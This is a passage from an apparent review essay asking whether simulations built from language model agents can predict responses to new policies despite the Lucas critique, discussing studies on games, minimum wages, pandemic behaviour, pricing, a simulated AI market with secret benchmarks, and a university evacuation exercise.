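Neither paper has more than a few sentences on Lucas, but their discussion of why language models can imitate people contains the steps of an argument.

The argument starts from the models' training text, which contains a great deal of people's writing about how they respond to incentives. Horton and colleagues mention text about how to negotiate a job offer, how many hours to work and what to do when prices rise. The training data also include most published social science, and therefore contain many of the reasons behind people's behavior that the old macroeconomic equations left out.

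Economists tend to distrust what people say about their choices and prefer to observe what they choose. Horton and colleagues reply that in much of the text models learn from, people have no motive to mislead, because they are explaining their plans to third parties or recording what they bought. In one of their examples, the head of a construction company finds it useful to read upside down, because people across the table often write down the price they would accept. That anecdote is now online, so future models can learn from it.

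An experimenter can give a language model agent a new rule by stating it in the prompt, whereas most economic models accept only the inputs their designers planned for. Horton and colleagues give the example of a well-known formula for how people divide money between themselves and one other person, which makes no prediction if a third person joins. With a language model agent, the experimenter can include the third person by adding a sentence to the prompt.

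Finally, the agent has to work out a response. Horton and colleagues think language models often resemble a game theory student who has learned what an equilibrium is and can find one in an unfamiliar game, rather than one who has memorised the answer to the prisoner's dilemma.

In the audit example, an agent playing a firm with a compliance cost of $6 million should start to comply once the experimenter tells it that the audit rate will rise from 10% to 40%. It can work this out by multiplying the fine by the new audit rate and comparing the result with its compliance cost, so it needs no data from any year with a 40% rate.

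A structural model gets the same answer, but someone has to translate each new circumstance into its parameters. An agent could respond directly to a news report that the regulator has hired only half of its auditors. An experimenter who uses agents also does not have to assume rational expectations. An agent given ninety pages of legislation may misread them, as a compliance officer might, though perhaps not in the same way. Critics reply that the language model itself learned from text written under old rules. Even so, an agent told about the 40% rate has an advantage over an equation with no variable for the announcement.

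Horton and colleagues also checked whether the models were just reciting famous studies. In a 1986 survey, 82% of people thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. The researchers gave GPT-4 agents various political views and tried new prices from $16 to $100. The agents generally judged larger increases less fair, and left-wing agents judged them more harshly than right-wing ones. The researchers then had GPT-4 write ten new stories designed to produce different answers, and the political pattern remained. This suggests that the agents can apply a pattern to new cases. But the researchers didn't ask people about the new versions, so the results don't show whether the agents' answers match what people would say.

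### A minimum wage for simulated employers

The experiment in their paper closest to a policy change is about hiring. An agent plays an employer who must hire one of two applicants for a dishwashing job. One has a year of experience and asks for $12 to $17 an hour, depending on the scenario. The other has no experience and asks for $13. Half of the scenarios have a minimum wage of $15, and the program raises any lower request to that amount. The researchers also varied whether the prompt gives $12 as the typical wage for the job, which they call a reference wage. They ran each of the 24 scenarios five times on 43 language models.

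The table shows how the minimum wage changed the average hire. The last row, for comparison, uses a simple hand-written rule under which the employer hires the experienced applicant unless that costs over $3 an hour more.

| Employer | Change in hourly wage | Change in experience |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, no reference wage | +$1.31 | +0.08 years |
| Agents, reference wage of $12 | +$1.98 | +0.27 years |
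| Hand-written rule | +$1.67 | +0.17 years |

The wage was almost certain to rise, since the agents had to hire someone and nobody could earn less than $15. The shift towards experience is more informative. In *Price Floors and Employer Preferences*, Horton (2025) found a similar shift among real firms in an online labour market, where each firm faced a randomly chosen minimum wage. The firms that hired chose more productive workers.

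Adding the reference wage made the effect on pay about 50% larger and more than tripled the effect on experience. Horton and colleagues suggest that an agent without a reference wage guesses one from the applicants' requests. A human manager might well do the same. But the minimum wage raises those requests and therefore the guess, so the experiment changes two things at once. The estimated effect of a rule in a policy simulation can thus depend heavily on background facts that the experimenter leaves out of the prompt.

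The experiment is weak evidence about the Lucas critique. The hand-written rule, which contains no reasoning about policy, gives results between those of the two sets of agents. Without the minimum wage, the experienced applicant costs up to $4 more than the other. With it, the difference is never more than $2, so an employer with fixed preferences will hire experienced applicants more often. The agents also never learn that there is a minimum wage, because the prompt shows only the higher wage requests. The experiment therefore tests whether they respond sensibly to changed prices, which is necessary for the argument but far from enough to establish it.

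The design also leaves out some of the most important responses, because the simulated employer must fill one position. In the field experiment, fewer firms hired anyone and hours worked fell substantially. Horton attributes part of the fall in hours to the more productive workers, who finished projects faster. When the platform later introduced a minimum wage for the whole market, firms posted far fewer of the jobs that would otherwise have paid less than the minimum.

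### Preferences taken from economic theory

An agent that reasons well can still be a poor model of people. For example, in a game from a 2012 study by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. If you expect the other player to ask for 20, your best request is 19. If you expect them to have thought of that, your best request is 18, and so on. Of 108 students, 62% chose 17 or 18. When Manning and Horton had GPT-4o play the game 1,000 times without further instructions, it chose 19 in 87% of cases.

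To address this, the researchers base their prompts on a theory of the behaviour in question, in this case that people differ in how many steps ahead they think. They wrote ten prompts, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker", and looked for the mixture that best matched the students. In that mixture, about 47% of the agents received the prompt quoted here and 34% a similar one with zero to five steps. Most of the rest picked low numbers at random or took the safest option. The researchers then tested the same mixture on other games.

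They explain the need for theory with a different game, in which one person decides how much of $20 to give to another. If people give between $6 and $9, the prompt "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9" fits the data perfectly but makes no sense when there is only $5 to share. The prompt "You are self-interested but fair" may work for both amounts. The two prompts differ in almost the same way as a reduced-form relation and a structural model.

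For the first test, Manning and Horton used two variants of the shekel game that Arad and Rubinstein had also tried on students. In the "costless" variant, any request below 20 guarantees 17 shekels. In the "cycle" variant, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other player asks for 11. These small rule changes raised the share of students choosing 19 or 20 from 18% in the basic game to 55% in the costless variant and 60% in the cycle variant. The next table gives the distance from the students' choices in each game, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

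| Game | Students' choices in the basic game | GPT-4o without instructions | Theory-based agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (used for fitting) | 0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Costless | 1.26 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Cycle | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

How students played the basic game was a very poor guide to how they played the variants. The theory-based agents predicted the variants much better, although the researchers had fitted them only to the basic game. This is the best evidence in either paper for the claim about Lucas, because it shows agents anticipating how behaviour shifts with the rules. Prompts without theory failed. A mixture of agents who each always pick the same number matched the basic game perfectly but did worse than plain GPT-4o on both variants. A mixture of historical figures, with 89% of the weight on Julius Caesar, barely fitted even the basic game.

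Because GPT-4o may have learned the 2012 results in training, Manning and Horton also invented four games with other number ranges and recruited 955 people online to play them. The theory-based agents' error was 53% to 73% lower than plain GPT-4o's. In two of the games, the agents predicted the new players' choices better than the students' choices did.

For the largest test, the researchers drew 1,500 games at random from a population of 883,320, which differ in the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the way to win it. They analysed the choices of 4,249 people in 1,490 of these games and compared how much probability each method had given to those choices. The theory-based agents gave 1.54 times as much as plain GPT-4o. They gave 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model, an established theory of players who think a limited number of steps ahead, and 1.38 times as much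 as Nash equilibrium, the standard solution for perfectly rational players.

But they gave only 1.22 times as much as a uniform guess, which treats every option as equally likely. The uniform guess therefore did better than all three of the other methods, so beating them was not very hard. The agents' favourite option matched people's choice in 24% of cases.

Gains were also smaller in games about sharing money. Manning and Horton gave agents different degrees of selfishness, fairness and concern for the total payoff, fitted these to six old experiments and predicted how 494 people would choose in eight new three-player games. The agents' predictions of the share of people choosing an option were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for plain GPT-4o. Horton and colleagues tried a similar mixture on older two-stage games with four language models, and it roughly halved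 the average squared error, from 0.182 to 0.094.

The remedy makes language model agents more like the structural models that macroeconomists built. The mixture of one-step and three-step thinkers serves as a deep parameter, which the researcher must assume stays the same in the new game. If a new rule made people think harder, for example because the stakes were higher, the old mixture would be wrong. The language model lets the researcher apply the theory to situations for which nobody has written an equation. So the agents may escape the critique where hard-coded rules would not, but, as with structural models, it is an open question whether their deep parameters stay fixed.

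### Adaptation among 8.4 million simulated New Yorkers

The agents in these games make a single choice, but most policies affect many people who react to one another for months. Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, made an early attempt to model these reactions by simulating all 8.4 million residents of New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic.

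Asking a language model about every resident each week would have cost far too much, so Chopra and colleagues grouped residents into "archetypes" by characteristics such as age, gender and income. They asked GPT-3.5 several times whether a person of each type would isolate at home and whether they would work. The prompt gave the number of new cases, the length of the pandemic and any stimulus payment that month. The program treated the share of "yes" answers as a probability and used it to draw a separate decision for each resident. About 400 queries covered one decision for the whole city. Residents who went to work could infect others, which raised the case numbers in later prompts.

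The simulated changes in employment correlated positively with official data in three of the city's five boroughs, and the fit improved when the prompt included more information. Chopra and colleagues then calibrated three versions of the simulation to past data and compared their forecasts. The version with archetypes had a mean squared error of 24.6 for unemployment and 95 for infections. The version with fixed-rule agents had errors of 41.1 and 2,915. The third version queried the language model separately for each resident but simulated only 300 of them. It had the largest errors, 57.0 and 4,312, so more individual reasoning didn't make up for simulating too few people.

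Chopra and colleagues also cite Lucas as the reason for running counterfactuals. In one, they told the agents that the pandemic had lasted 30 weeks longer than it had. Fewer agents isolated, and the simulated wave grew. In another, a variant as infectious as Omicron arrived early and caused a smaller wave than the real Omicron did later, when people were more tired of precautions. These results are plausible, but they test a change of date and a change of virus, not a new rule, and there is no real outcome to compare them with. Chopra and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-3.5 may have had information about the pandemic that people lacked at the time.

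The agents adapt to events more than to policy rules. Their prompt includes this month's stimulus payment but nothing about future ones, so a resident who expects another cheque and one who expects none get the same prompt. Lucas's example of the investment tax credit depended on this difference in expectations. An experimenter could add a sentence about future payments to the prompt, but would then need evidence that the agents react to it as people would. *Large Population Models* (2025) reports that simulations built with the same software framework are already helping to plan vaccine distribution and track supply chains.

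Agents can also adapt by trial and error. In *LLM Economist*, 100 simulated workers know their tax rates and adjust their hours after seeing whether the last change left them better or worse off. They took about 120 steps to stabilize after a tax change. When the simulated planner revised taxes every 8 steps, social welfare reached only 62% of the theoretical optimum, compared with 90% when it revised them every 128 steps. An experimenter who measures a policy's effect too early may therefore record the transition instead of the eventual result. The benchmark was economic theory, so the experiment does not show whether real workers would adjust at a similar speed or in the same way.

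### What the proponents concede

Horton and colleagues regard simulations as closer to economic theory than to data. They recommend them for exploring ideas and designing experiments, but say the results still need to be confirmed with people. This concession is more notable because all three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software they used.

Both papers also acknowledge that no statistical procedure can guarantee accuracy in an arbitrary new setting without a correct causal model. Manning and Horton could calculate confidence intervals that apply to the 883,320 games because they had people play a random sample of them. To get a similar guarantee for AI laws, researchers would have to define a family of possible laws, have a random sample of them enacted and observe the results. They could more realistically have people play a large family of audit games for money,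 but that would show how individuals respond to audits in a game, and AI companies may respond differently.

Horton and colleagues say the main limitation today is the lack of a systematic account of where simulations are accurate. They expect the best results where researchers can write the mechanism as clear instructions, the subject is common in digital text, and human data exist for related tasks. The audit rule easily meets the first condition. The second is doubtful because companies rarely publish their discussions of whether to comply, though public writing about AI regulation is plentiful. For the third, researchers could fit agents to companies' responses to one privacy law, check them against responses to another, and only then use them to simulate responses to an AI law.

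## The case that the critique applies to the language model itself

The argument that agents escape the critique holds only if a language model can work out how people would respond to a new rule. Critics suspect that the model mostly reproduces how people responded to old rules. In that case it resembles the analyst's fitted line in the audit example, although it has billions of parameters instead of two.

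### Weights fitted to text from past rules

A language model is first trained to predict text. Its developer runs it on an enormous amount of writing and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it gives high probabilities to the words that came next. People wrote that text while living under particular laws, and what they wrote about fines, inspections and compliance depends on what was sensible under those laws. The weights stop changing when training ends.

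To test a new rule, an experimenter changes the prompt but keeps the model's weights. In Lucas's terms, this looks like putting a new x into the equation and keeping the old θ. Horton and colleagues could answer that the response can still change because the prompt contains the rule. But a model can accept a new rule as an input without having learned the right response to it. Either its training text has to show how responses vary with the rule, or the model has to derive the response from what firms want and what compliance costs them. There is very little text about how companies responded to past AI laws, so the model has to rely mostly on reasoning.

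The most direct evidence that models can confuse the two comes from a study of supermarket prices. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) surveyed about 1,000 Americans on whether they would buy each of 40 products at randomly chosen prices, from zero to twice the normal price, and put the same question to GPT-4o-mini. As the price rose, people bought less, but the simulated shoppers first bought more and then less, even when prices of zero were excluded.

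The researchers then had the model fill in details that the prompt had left out. When the product's price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for competing products and for the shopper's last purchase. This is realistic, since a shop that charges more for juice often charges more for other things, but it ruins an experiment that is supposed to change only one price. In the causal notation Gui and Toubia use, the experimenter wants P(purchase | do(price)), the probability of a purchase when someone sets the price, while the training text mostly reflects P(purchase | price), the probability when the price happens to have that value.

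The same confusion could affect the audit example. Regulators tend to audit heavily where an industry is dangerous or defiant, so in text about the real world, a 40% audit rate may appear alongside poor compliance. An agent told about the new rate might act like a firm in such an industry.

Gui and Toubia reduced the error by stating in the prompt that the price was random. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the purchase probability fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, and every other model they tested improved too. Also training the model on the survey answers cut the error to 11 points, even for product types left out of that training. Adding more background was less reliable. Once the prompt fixed the price of a competing drink, simulated shoppers always bought Coca-Cola when it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. For a policy simulation, these results suggest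 telling agents why the regulator changed the rule. They also suggest that wording helps less than data on real responses, and there is hardly any such data yet for AI laws.

### Four ways to misjudge a new rule

An agent may simply repeat behaviour that was typical of the old rule, so that compliance stays near 20% whatever the regulator announces.

Bin Tareaf (2026) tested for this in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, using the ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other a share of 100 points. Normally both get nothing if the second player refuses, and people often refuse offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the game so that refusing gives the second player 40 points, so accepting less is a mistake. Only one of twelve small open models adjusted its threshold correctly. Another refused offers of 30 or less but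 accepted 33 and 37, so it applied the usual human threshold even though this lost points. A third accepted every offer, even 10 points. The model that succeeded was the only one its developers had trained specifically to reason. Today's leading models are far more capable than these twelve, so this failure is probably becoming rarer, at least where simple arithmetic gives the answer.

A simulation can predict the wrong compliance rate even when its agents calculate correctly, if they start from the wrong costs. Suppose the agents act as if compliance costs ranged evenly from zero to $20 million, when the real range is zero to $10 million. They understand the announcement and correctly calculate the new expected fine of $8 million. But only 8/20 of them act as if their costs were below $8 million, so 40% comply, instead of the 80% that would comply under the real costs.

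A comparison with past data would reveal this mistake, because the same agents produce 10% compliance under the old rule, while the record shows 20%. It would not reveal other mistakes, such as the one in the last row of the table, where a fifth of the agents have costs spread evenly between zero and $2 million and the rest have costs spread evenly between $2 million and $18 million.

| Compliance costs that the agents act on | Comply at a 10% audit rate | Comply at a 40% audit rate |
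|---|---|---|
| $0–10 million (the real firms) | 20% | 80% |
| $0–20 million | 10% | 40% |
| $0–2 million for a fifth, $2–18 million for the rest | 20% | 50% |

The agents in the last row match the record perfectly but underestimate compliance under the new rule by 30 percentage points, because the old data show only how many firms have costs below $2 million, not how many have costs between $2 million and $8 million.

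An experimenter who knows firms' real costs can put them in the prompts, but usually only the firms know them, so the model has to estimate them from public text. Horton and colleagues note that people often have no motive to mislead when they write about their choices, but a company lobbying against a law has an obvious motive to exaggerate what it would cost. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues describe a further problem with private information in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. A model that imitates people who acted on facts missing from its input may treat its own actions as evidence about those facts. For example, an agent that skips the safety tests in January could infer in February that its costs must be high, although nobody gave it a cost.

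Language models also tend to produce too little variety among firms, and the audit example depends on that variety. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports that agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's.

Even an agent with the right costs can go wrong by ignoring how other firms will adapt. Suppose there are 100 firms, and the regulator announces 40 audits a year, starting with firms that have not filed test results. If each agent considers only its own position, it puts its chance of an audit at 40%, and 80 firms comply. But the regulator can then audit all 20 firms without results, so each is certain to be fined $20 million, which is more than any firm's costs. Firms that foresee this will all comply.

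Simulated agents could also learn this from experience, as real firms might, but some evidence suggests that they learn differently. In the public goods game, four players decide over ten rounds how many points to contribute to a common pool. People typically start by contributing about half of their points and give less over time. Bin Tareaf compared eleven models with people. Eight matched people in the first round, but none did in the last, and seven contributed more at the end than at the start. A simple hand-written rule, under which players respond to what others contribute, reproduced the human decline. Letting players spend points to punish one another raised contributions in a well-known experiment with people but lowered them in four of the nine models with usable data, which is a concern for simulations of enforcement. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*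 (2025) also found that models adapted more slowly than people when the other player switched strategy midway through a repeated game.

The remaining problem comes from the training that turns a base model, which simply predicts text, into a helpful assistant. Most simulations use assistants, which have some habits that real firms don't share. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, warn that safety training makes agents avoid conflict and drift towards polite agreement. Suppose that a new rule would raise compliance among real firms from 20% to 80%. If 70 of 100 simulated agents comply with any rule just because it is the law, and the other 30 behave like the real firms, simulated compliance rises from 76% to 94%. The simulated effect is then 18 percentage points instead of 60.

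*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) measured the effect of this training on 120 pairs of models, each a base model and an assistant from the same developer. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made while bargaining, negotiating, judging a seller's claims or playing repeated games. The base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Prompts that described the player as selfish did not close the gap. In single-round games, however, the assistants did better about four times as often as the base models.

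Shapira and colleagues conclude that assistant training pulls predictions towards how people ought to behave. This makes predictions more accurate when people do behave that way, but less accurate when they bluff or retaliate. A company with a legal department may make a single compliance decision roughly as textbook theory predicts, so the training might even improve a simulation of that decision. Years of dealing with the same regulator are more like a repeated game, where bluffing and retaliation could make the predictions less accurate.

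*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a dataset of experiments with 208,021 participants. Assistant training made models only slightly less human-like, but the effect grew between generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. It isn't inevitable, since a model that researchers trained further on human choices became better at predicting people in experiments outside its training data.

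### Why fluent reasoning is weak evidence

An agent with any of these faults could write the same memo: "The higher audit rate increases our exposure, so we are bringing our safety tests forward." A researcher who reads it will probably find it sensible, and it is, but it doesn't show how many firms would act that way or at what audit rate they would start.

The main complaint in Li and Tao's (2026) position paper, *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, is that researchers mostly design and test agents to stay in role and sound plausible, but many different decision rules can produce equally plausible text. Li and Tao mention a change in audit probability as a policy that such simulations can easily get wrong. The real policy works by changing what happens to firms, but a simulation built around conversation may only be able to represent it as another sentence in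 the prompt.

Many researchers have nevertheless relied on plausibility. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies in which language model agents interact. Fifteen relied only on subjective assessments, and 22 used them as their main method. In these assessments, the researchers, paid raters or sometimes another language model judge whether the behaviour looks believable. Some studies used more objective measures but checked the wrong thing, such as writing style in a simulation meant to explain how networks behave. Most of the 35 reported a single run. The review covers papers found in March 2025, so practice may have improved since.

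Taillandier and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "Fluency Fallacy", in which a well-written justification keeps evaluators from noticing a bad decision. They advise hiding the agents' explanations and letting evaluators see only the recorded actions. They also recommend reversing an incentive to see whether the agents' decisions reverse too. In the audit example, this would mean paying firms to skip the tests. Agents that still comply are probably not responding to incentives.

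### Why validation is harder than for hand-written rules

Even in hand-written simulations, several different rules can produce the same overall pattern. But a critic who doubts a hand-written rule, such as the one Dave and colleagues used to tie safety budgets to the regulator's actions, can change a number in it and rerun the program. The critic can't do this with a language model because its weights contain no such number.

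A match with past data is therefore weaker evidence about the cause. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* names three possible sources of the same result: the model may recall it from training, follow the role in its prompt, or produce it through real interaction between agents. In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) use the philosopher Carl Craver's example of a slide rule, which multiplies correctly using two sticks with logarithmic scales, though most people do not multiply that way. They conclude that a simulation which merely reproduces a pattern cannot support claims about new interventions. They also criticise researchers who test whether individual agents work and then make claims about the whole simulated society.

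Language models can also react to details that should not matter. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed two actions, one model's rate of cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. Only 8 of 71 such format changes had a significant effect, but an experimenter can't tell in advance which ones will. A sceptic has to repeat the policy comparison with different wordings and models, as *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) recommends.

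These repetitions cost money. Larooij and Törnberg consider a modest simulation with 100,000 calls to a language model, which at OpenAI's June 2025 prices cost $5 per run with the cheapest model and $100 with a better one. Varying two settings over ten values each, with ten repetitions of each combination, takes 1,000 runs, which cost $5,000 or $100,000. A hand-written model of similar size can often run on an ordinary computer for almost nothing.

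### What remains after the obvious reply

Defenders of language model agents can reply that structural models also rest on assumed parameters, and that even "deep" parameters have turned out to change over time. An economist who wrongly assumed costs of zero to $20 million would also predict 40% compliance. This reply is correct and refutes the simplest version of the objection, that agents cannot be trusted because their behaviour depends on unverified assumptions.

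Other people can find a mistaken assumption more easily in an economist's model than in a simulation with language model agents. The economist states the assumption openly, and a critic can survey firms about their costs. Li and Tao observe that removing explicit structure from a simulation only "relocates" its assumptions into prompts and interfaces, where they are harder to check. The language model's weights also contain hidden assumptions that not even the experimenter chose.

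An experimenter can recover some of the implied parameters by running the simulation at many audit rates. If 25% of agents comply at an audit rate of 25%, where the expected fine is $5 million, the agents act as if a quarter of firms had compliance costs below $5 million. Repeating this at other rates gives the whole range of implied costs, which industry experts can compare with their own estimates. The method works only if the implied costs stay the same when the prompt is reworded. If they change, the simulation has no stable parameter to check, which is a worse problem than having a wrong one.

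Improving the models alone will not remove the objection. Better reasoning should make agents less likely to repeat old behaviour or overlook how other firms will respond, but it cannot supply compliance costs that firms have never disclosed. The results from Qwen also suggest that newer assistants may behave less like people than older ones do.

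## The case for exploring possibilities without predicting effects

Some researchers accept that simulations may never reliably predict a policy's effects. They instead use simulations to find things that could happen, such as a loophole companies might use or a gap in an emergency plan, and rely on other methods to establish whether those things would happen.

Suppose the audit law exempts firms below a certain size, and in one simulated run a firm splits in two so that both halves fall below the limit. The people drafting the law can confirm the loophole by rereading the draft, and can add a clause on related companies without knowing how many real firms would split. The simulation would therefore have been worth running even if its compliance costs were wrong and its manager was implausibly cunning.

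Lee (2026), in *Position*, makes a similar case for research on how AI will change jobs. Estimates from data depend on the institutions and technologies that existed when the data were collected, whereas a researcher can simulate workers and firms under ones that don't exist yet. Lee thinks such simulations could help generate and stress-test hypotheses alongside existing methods, but warns that the results will probably depend on how the researcher words the prompts and describes the agents.

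The Lucas critique applies to exploratory simulations as well as to forecasts. If people respond to a new rule in a way that the simulated agents can't, a forecast will be wrong, and an exploratory simulation will miss the response. A missed loophole can do much more harm than a false alarm, especially if the drafters stop looking after a thousand uneventful runs.

### Secret test questions in a simulated market

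Dave and colleagues built their simulated AI market, which has six companies and 51 groups of customers, to generate hypotheses, and they state that it does not predict any real market. Their most detailed hypothesis is about benchmarks whose questions the evaluator keeps secret. Secrecy makes it harder for companies to train their models for the test, so one would expect scores to be a better guide for customers.

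The simulation gives each company a level between 0 and 1 in each of six skills: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (longer tasks that require tools). A benchmark score is a weighted average of these levels plus some noise. Customer satisfaction is also a weighted average, but its weights reflect what the customers need. For example, software developers put 55% of the weight on coding, and hospitals put 48% on safety.

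The score–satisfaction gap is a benchmark's published score minus the average satisfaction of all customers, with more weight given to large groups and to those whose needs resemble the benchmark's own weights. If the gap is positive, customers get less than the score led them to expect.

Dave and colleagues represented secrecy by giving the secret version of each benchmark slightly different skill weights from the public version. In reality, this difference could arise because AI models have memorised the public questions, companies have trained for the format, or the evaluator chose secret questions that test other skills.

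An example with two skills shows why secrecy can help on one benchmark and hurt on another. Suppose a company's level is 70 out of 100 in reasoning and 50 in knowledge, and the secret version of each test moves a fifth of the total weight from the main skill to the other.

| Test | Weight on reasoning | Weight on knowledge | Score | Customer satisfaction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, public | 80% | 20% | 66 | 60 | 6 |
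| Maths, secret | 60% | 40% | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| Medicine, public | 20% | 80% | 54 | 52 | 2 |
| Medicine, secret | 40% | 60% | 58 | 52 | 6 |

If the company's skills stay the same, secrecy affects only the score, so

change in gap = sum over all skills of: skill level × (secret weight − public weight)

For the medical test, this is 70 × 0.2 − 50 × 0.2 = 4. The company scores higher because the secret questions reward reasoning, which it is good at, but its medical knowledge is no better and doctors are no more satisfied.

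In the full simulation, this happens with the Clinical Reasoning benchmark, which puts 65% of its weight on knowledge. The companies' research mostly follows what the benchmarks reward, and the 13 benchmarks on average put about 26% of their weight on reasoning and 16% on knowledge, so reasoning pulls ahead of knowledge over the 40 months. Secrecy widened the gap on Clinical Reasoning, Legal Reasoning and Instruction Following in all ten runs with language models, and on average narrowed it on the other ten benchmarks. As a check, Dave and colleagues also ran a version in which the secret questions kept the public weights and differed only in the timing and noise of the scores. Each benchmark's gap then widened in 40% to 70% of runs, close to what chance would produce.

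The simulation was needed because the formula requires the companies' skill levels at the end of the 40 months, after years of simulated investment had made their skills uneven. With their starting levels, the formula gives the wrong direction for three of the 13 benchmarks, including Clinical Reasoning.

Which benchmarks show a widening gap also depends on the researchers' choices, including the secret weights, which they wrote by hand. When they added a test of specialist knowledge to the opening set, in runs with hand-written rules, the medical and legal gaps no longer widened in any run. When they counted only customers who care mostly about safety, the result changed for four of the 13 benchmarks. The useful result is therefore a conditional hypothesis that secret questions can mislead customers if the questions shift credit towards skills in which companies have already invested heavily.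 Dave and colleagues did not test whether any real benchmark has this property, but an evaluator could examine its own questions to find out.

The language models contributed less to this finding than the rest of the simulation did. In 50 runs with hand-written rules, the same three gaps widened at least 96% of the time, and the two methods disagreed about the direction only for a benchmark whose gap hardly changed. Only the language model companies could see which benchmarks were secret. Two Claude models mentioned secrecy or delayed scores in about 32% of their monthly decisions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in about 14%, yet secrecy had much the same effect on the gaps. This agreement makes the finding more credible, but a modeller could also have reached it without language models, for about a thousandth of the $1 to $2 that each language model run cost.

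Dave and colleagues could trace the cause because ordinary code runs their market. Explanation becomes much harder when the outcome depends on conversations between agents, according to Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model*. They illustrate this with the Bass model of how new products spread, which has only two parameters. If F is the share of people who already own the product, then the share who buy it in the next year is

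(p + q × F) × (1 − F)

where p is the influence of advertising and q is the influence of other people. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.15, 1% of people buy in the first year, and 4.25% do in the year after ownership reaches half. Anyone can change q and see what word of mouth contributes.

Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the formula with language model agents, such as an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony. The modeller has to let one conversation stand for a year of contact, keep the agents from chatting about the weather, and tell them how to reach a decision. Each instruction makes the agents less spontaneous, but without them nobody could tell what caused the result. Zeng and colleagues conclude that such agents are too detailed to serve as an abstraction and too artificial to serve as an explanation. This criticism matters most when researchers want to understand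 a mechanism, and less when drafters are looking for loopholes, because they can confirm a loophole without knowing why an agent thought of it.

### Responses that the design leaves out

The two versions of the simulated market also agree for a less reassuring reason, which is that neither kind of company has much freedom to respond to secrecy. In both versions, the code directs research 80% towards what a company believes the benchmarks reward and 20% towards what its customers need. A language model can move money between research, safety and product, or prioritise one benchmark over another, but it cannot reduce the overall weight on benchmarks. A real company might do that once the questions became secret, or hire people to work out what they test. Lucas's objection to keeping θ fixed applies directly to that fixed 80% weighting.

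In the runs with hand-written rules, between 93% and 96% of the change in the gaps came from scoring the same skills with different weights, and hardly any came from companies developing different skills. Dave and colleagues did not repeat this calculation for the language models. They acknowledge that companies instructed to chase the secret weights might change which gaps widen.

Companies have even less chance to respond to the regulator. Their prompts never list its powers, the accident rates at which it tends to act or the minimum time between its interventions. Unless a news headline mentions an audit, a company notices only that its research has slowed down, and it can't tell this from bad luck. The language model companies know less about the regulator than the hand-written ones, which receive a record of its actions against them but can't reason about regulation.

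The design therefore includes the damage an intervention does but leaves out deterrence. In the audit example, compliance rises as soon as firms believe the announcement, before any inspector has visited. An announcement would have no effect in the simulated market because the companies would never hear of it. They would also learn nothing from seeing a rival punished, although such lessons are one of the main ways a small regulator can influence a large industry.

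Dave and colleagues removed the regulator from some runs with language models and found that the effects on market concentration were small or changed direction from run to run. They set this result aside, but someone looking for evidence that AI regulation achieves little could easily misuse it. Removing accidents, by contrast, consistently increased concentration. The leading company finished with 78% to 82% of the market, compared with 59% to 74% in the matching runs with accidents. This suggests a plausible hypothesis about how accidents limit concentration, because the simulation contains the process that would produce the effect.

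Even if the monthly message announced the regulator's rule, one run would not be enough to learn how companies respond. Dave and colleagues tried something similar by telling all the agents that an open-source company had matched the leading models at about a tenth of the training cost. The companies repeated this news in their written reasoning in every run. In the first run, four of the five other companies then raised the share of their budget that went to research by 3 to 9 percentage points. In three repeats, the changes ranged from a cut of 8 points to an increase of 4. A researcher who had stopped after the first run could have concluded that competition drives companies to spend more on research, which the repeats do not support.

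Dave and colleagues have also proposed, but not yet run, an experiment on audits. A company would promise a future safety budget, and the regulator would check later and penalise a broken promise. To test deterrence, the experimenter would have to tell the company about the check and the penalty before it makes its promise, and vary how likely the check is.

### A graduation ceremony with 13,000 agents

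The clearest case of a language model simulation changing an organisation's plans comes from a university. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* describes how Yuxuan Li, Sauvik Das and Hirokazu Shirado worked with a university's emergency preparedness team from May 2024 to August 2025. The team had never routinely used simulations. It usually improved the previous year's plan through discussion, and it did not promise to act on what the researchers produced.

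The simulation changed a great deal along the way, mostly because the staff told the researchers what was wrong with it.

| Version | Agents | How the staff reacted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students discuss a lockdown notice online | 100 | They saw no way to check it, partly because much of the real discussion takes place in private channels | The project switched to evacuating the graduation ceremony |
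| Students leave a simplified stadium | 500 | They missed aisles, bottlenecks, disabled people and the volunteers who direct the crowd | The researchers added them |
| Students leave the real stadium | 3,000 | They noticed that crowding began well before the exits | The team used recordings to train volunteers for the 2025 ceremony |
| Students and families leave together | About 13,000 | They found that it matched an ordinary exit, which takes about 20 minutes | The team explored emergencies |

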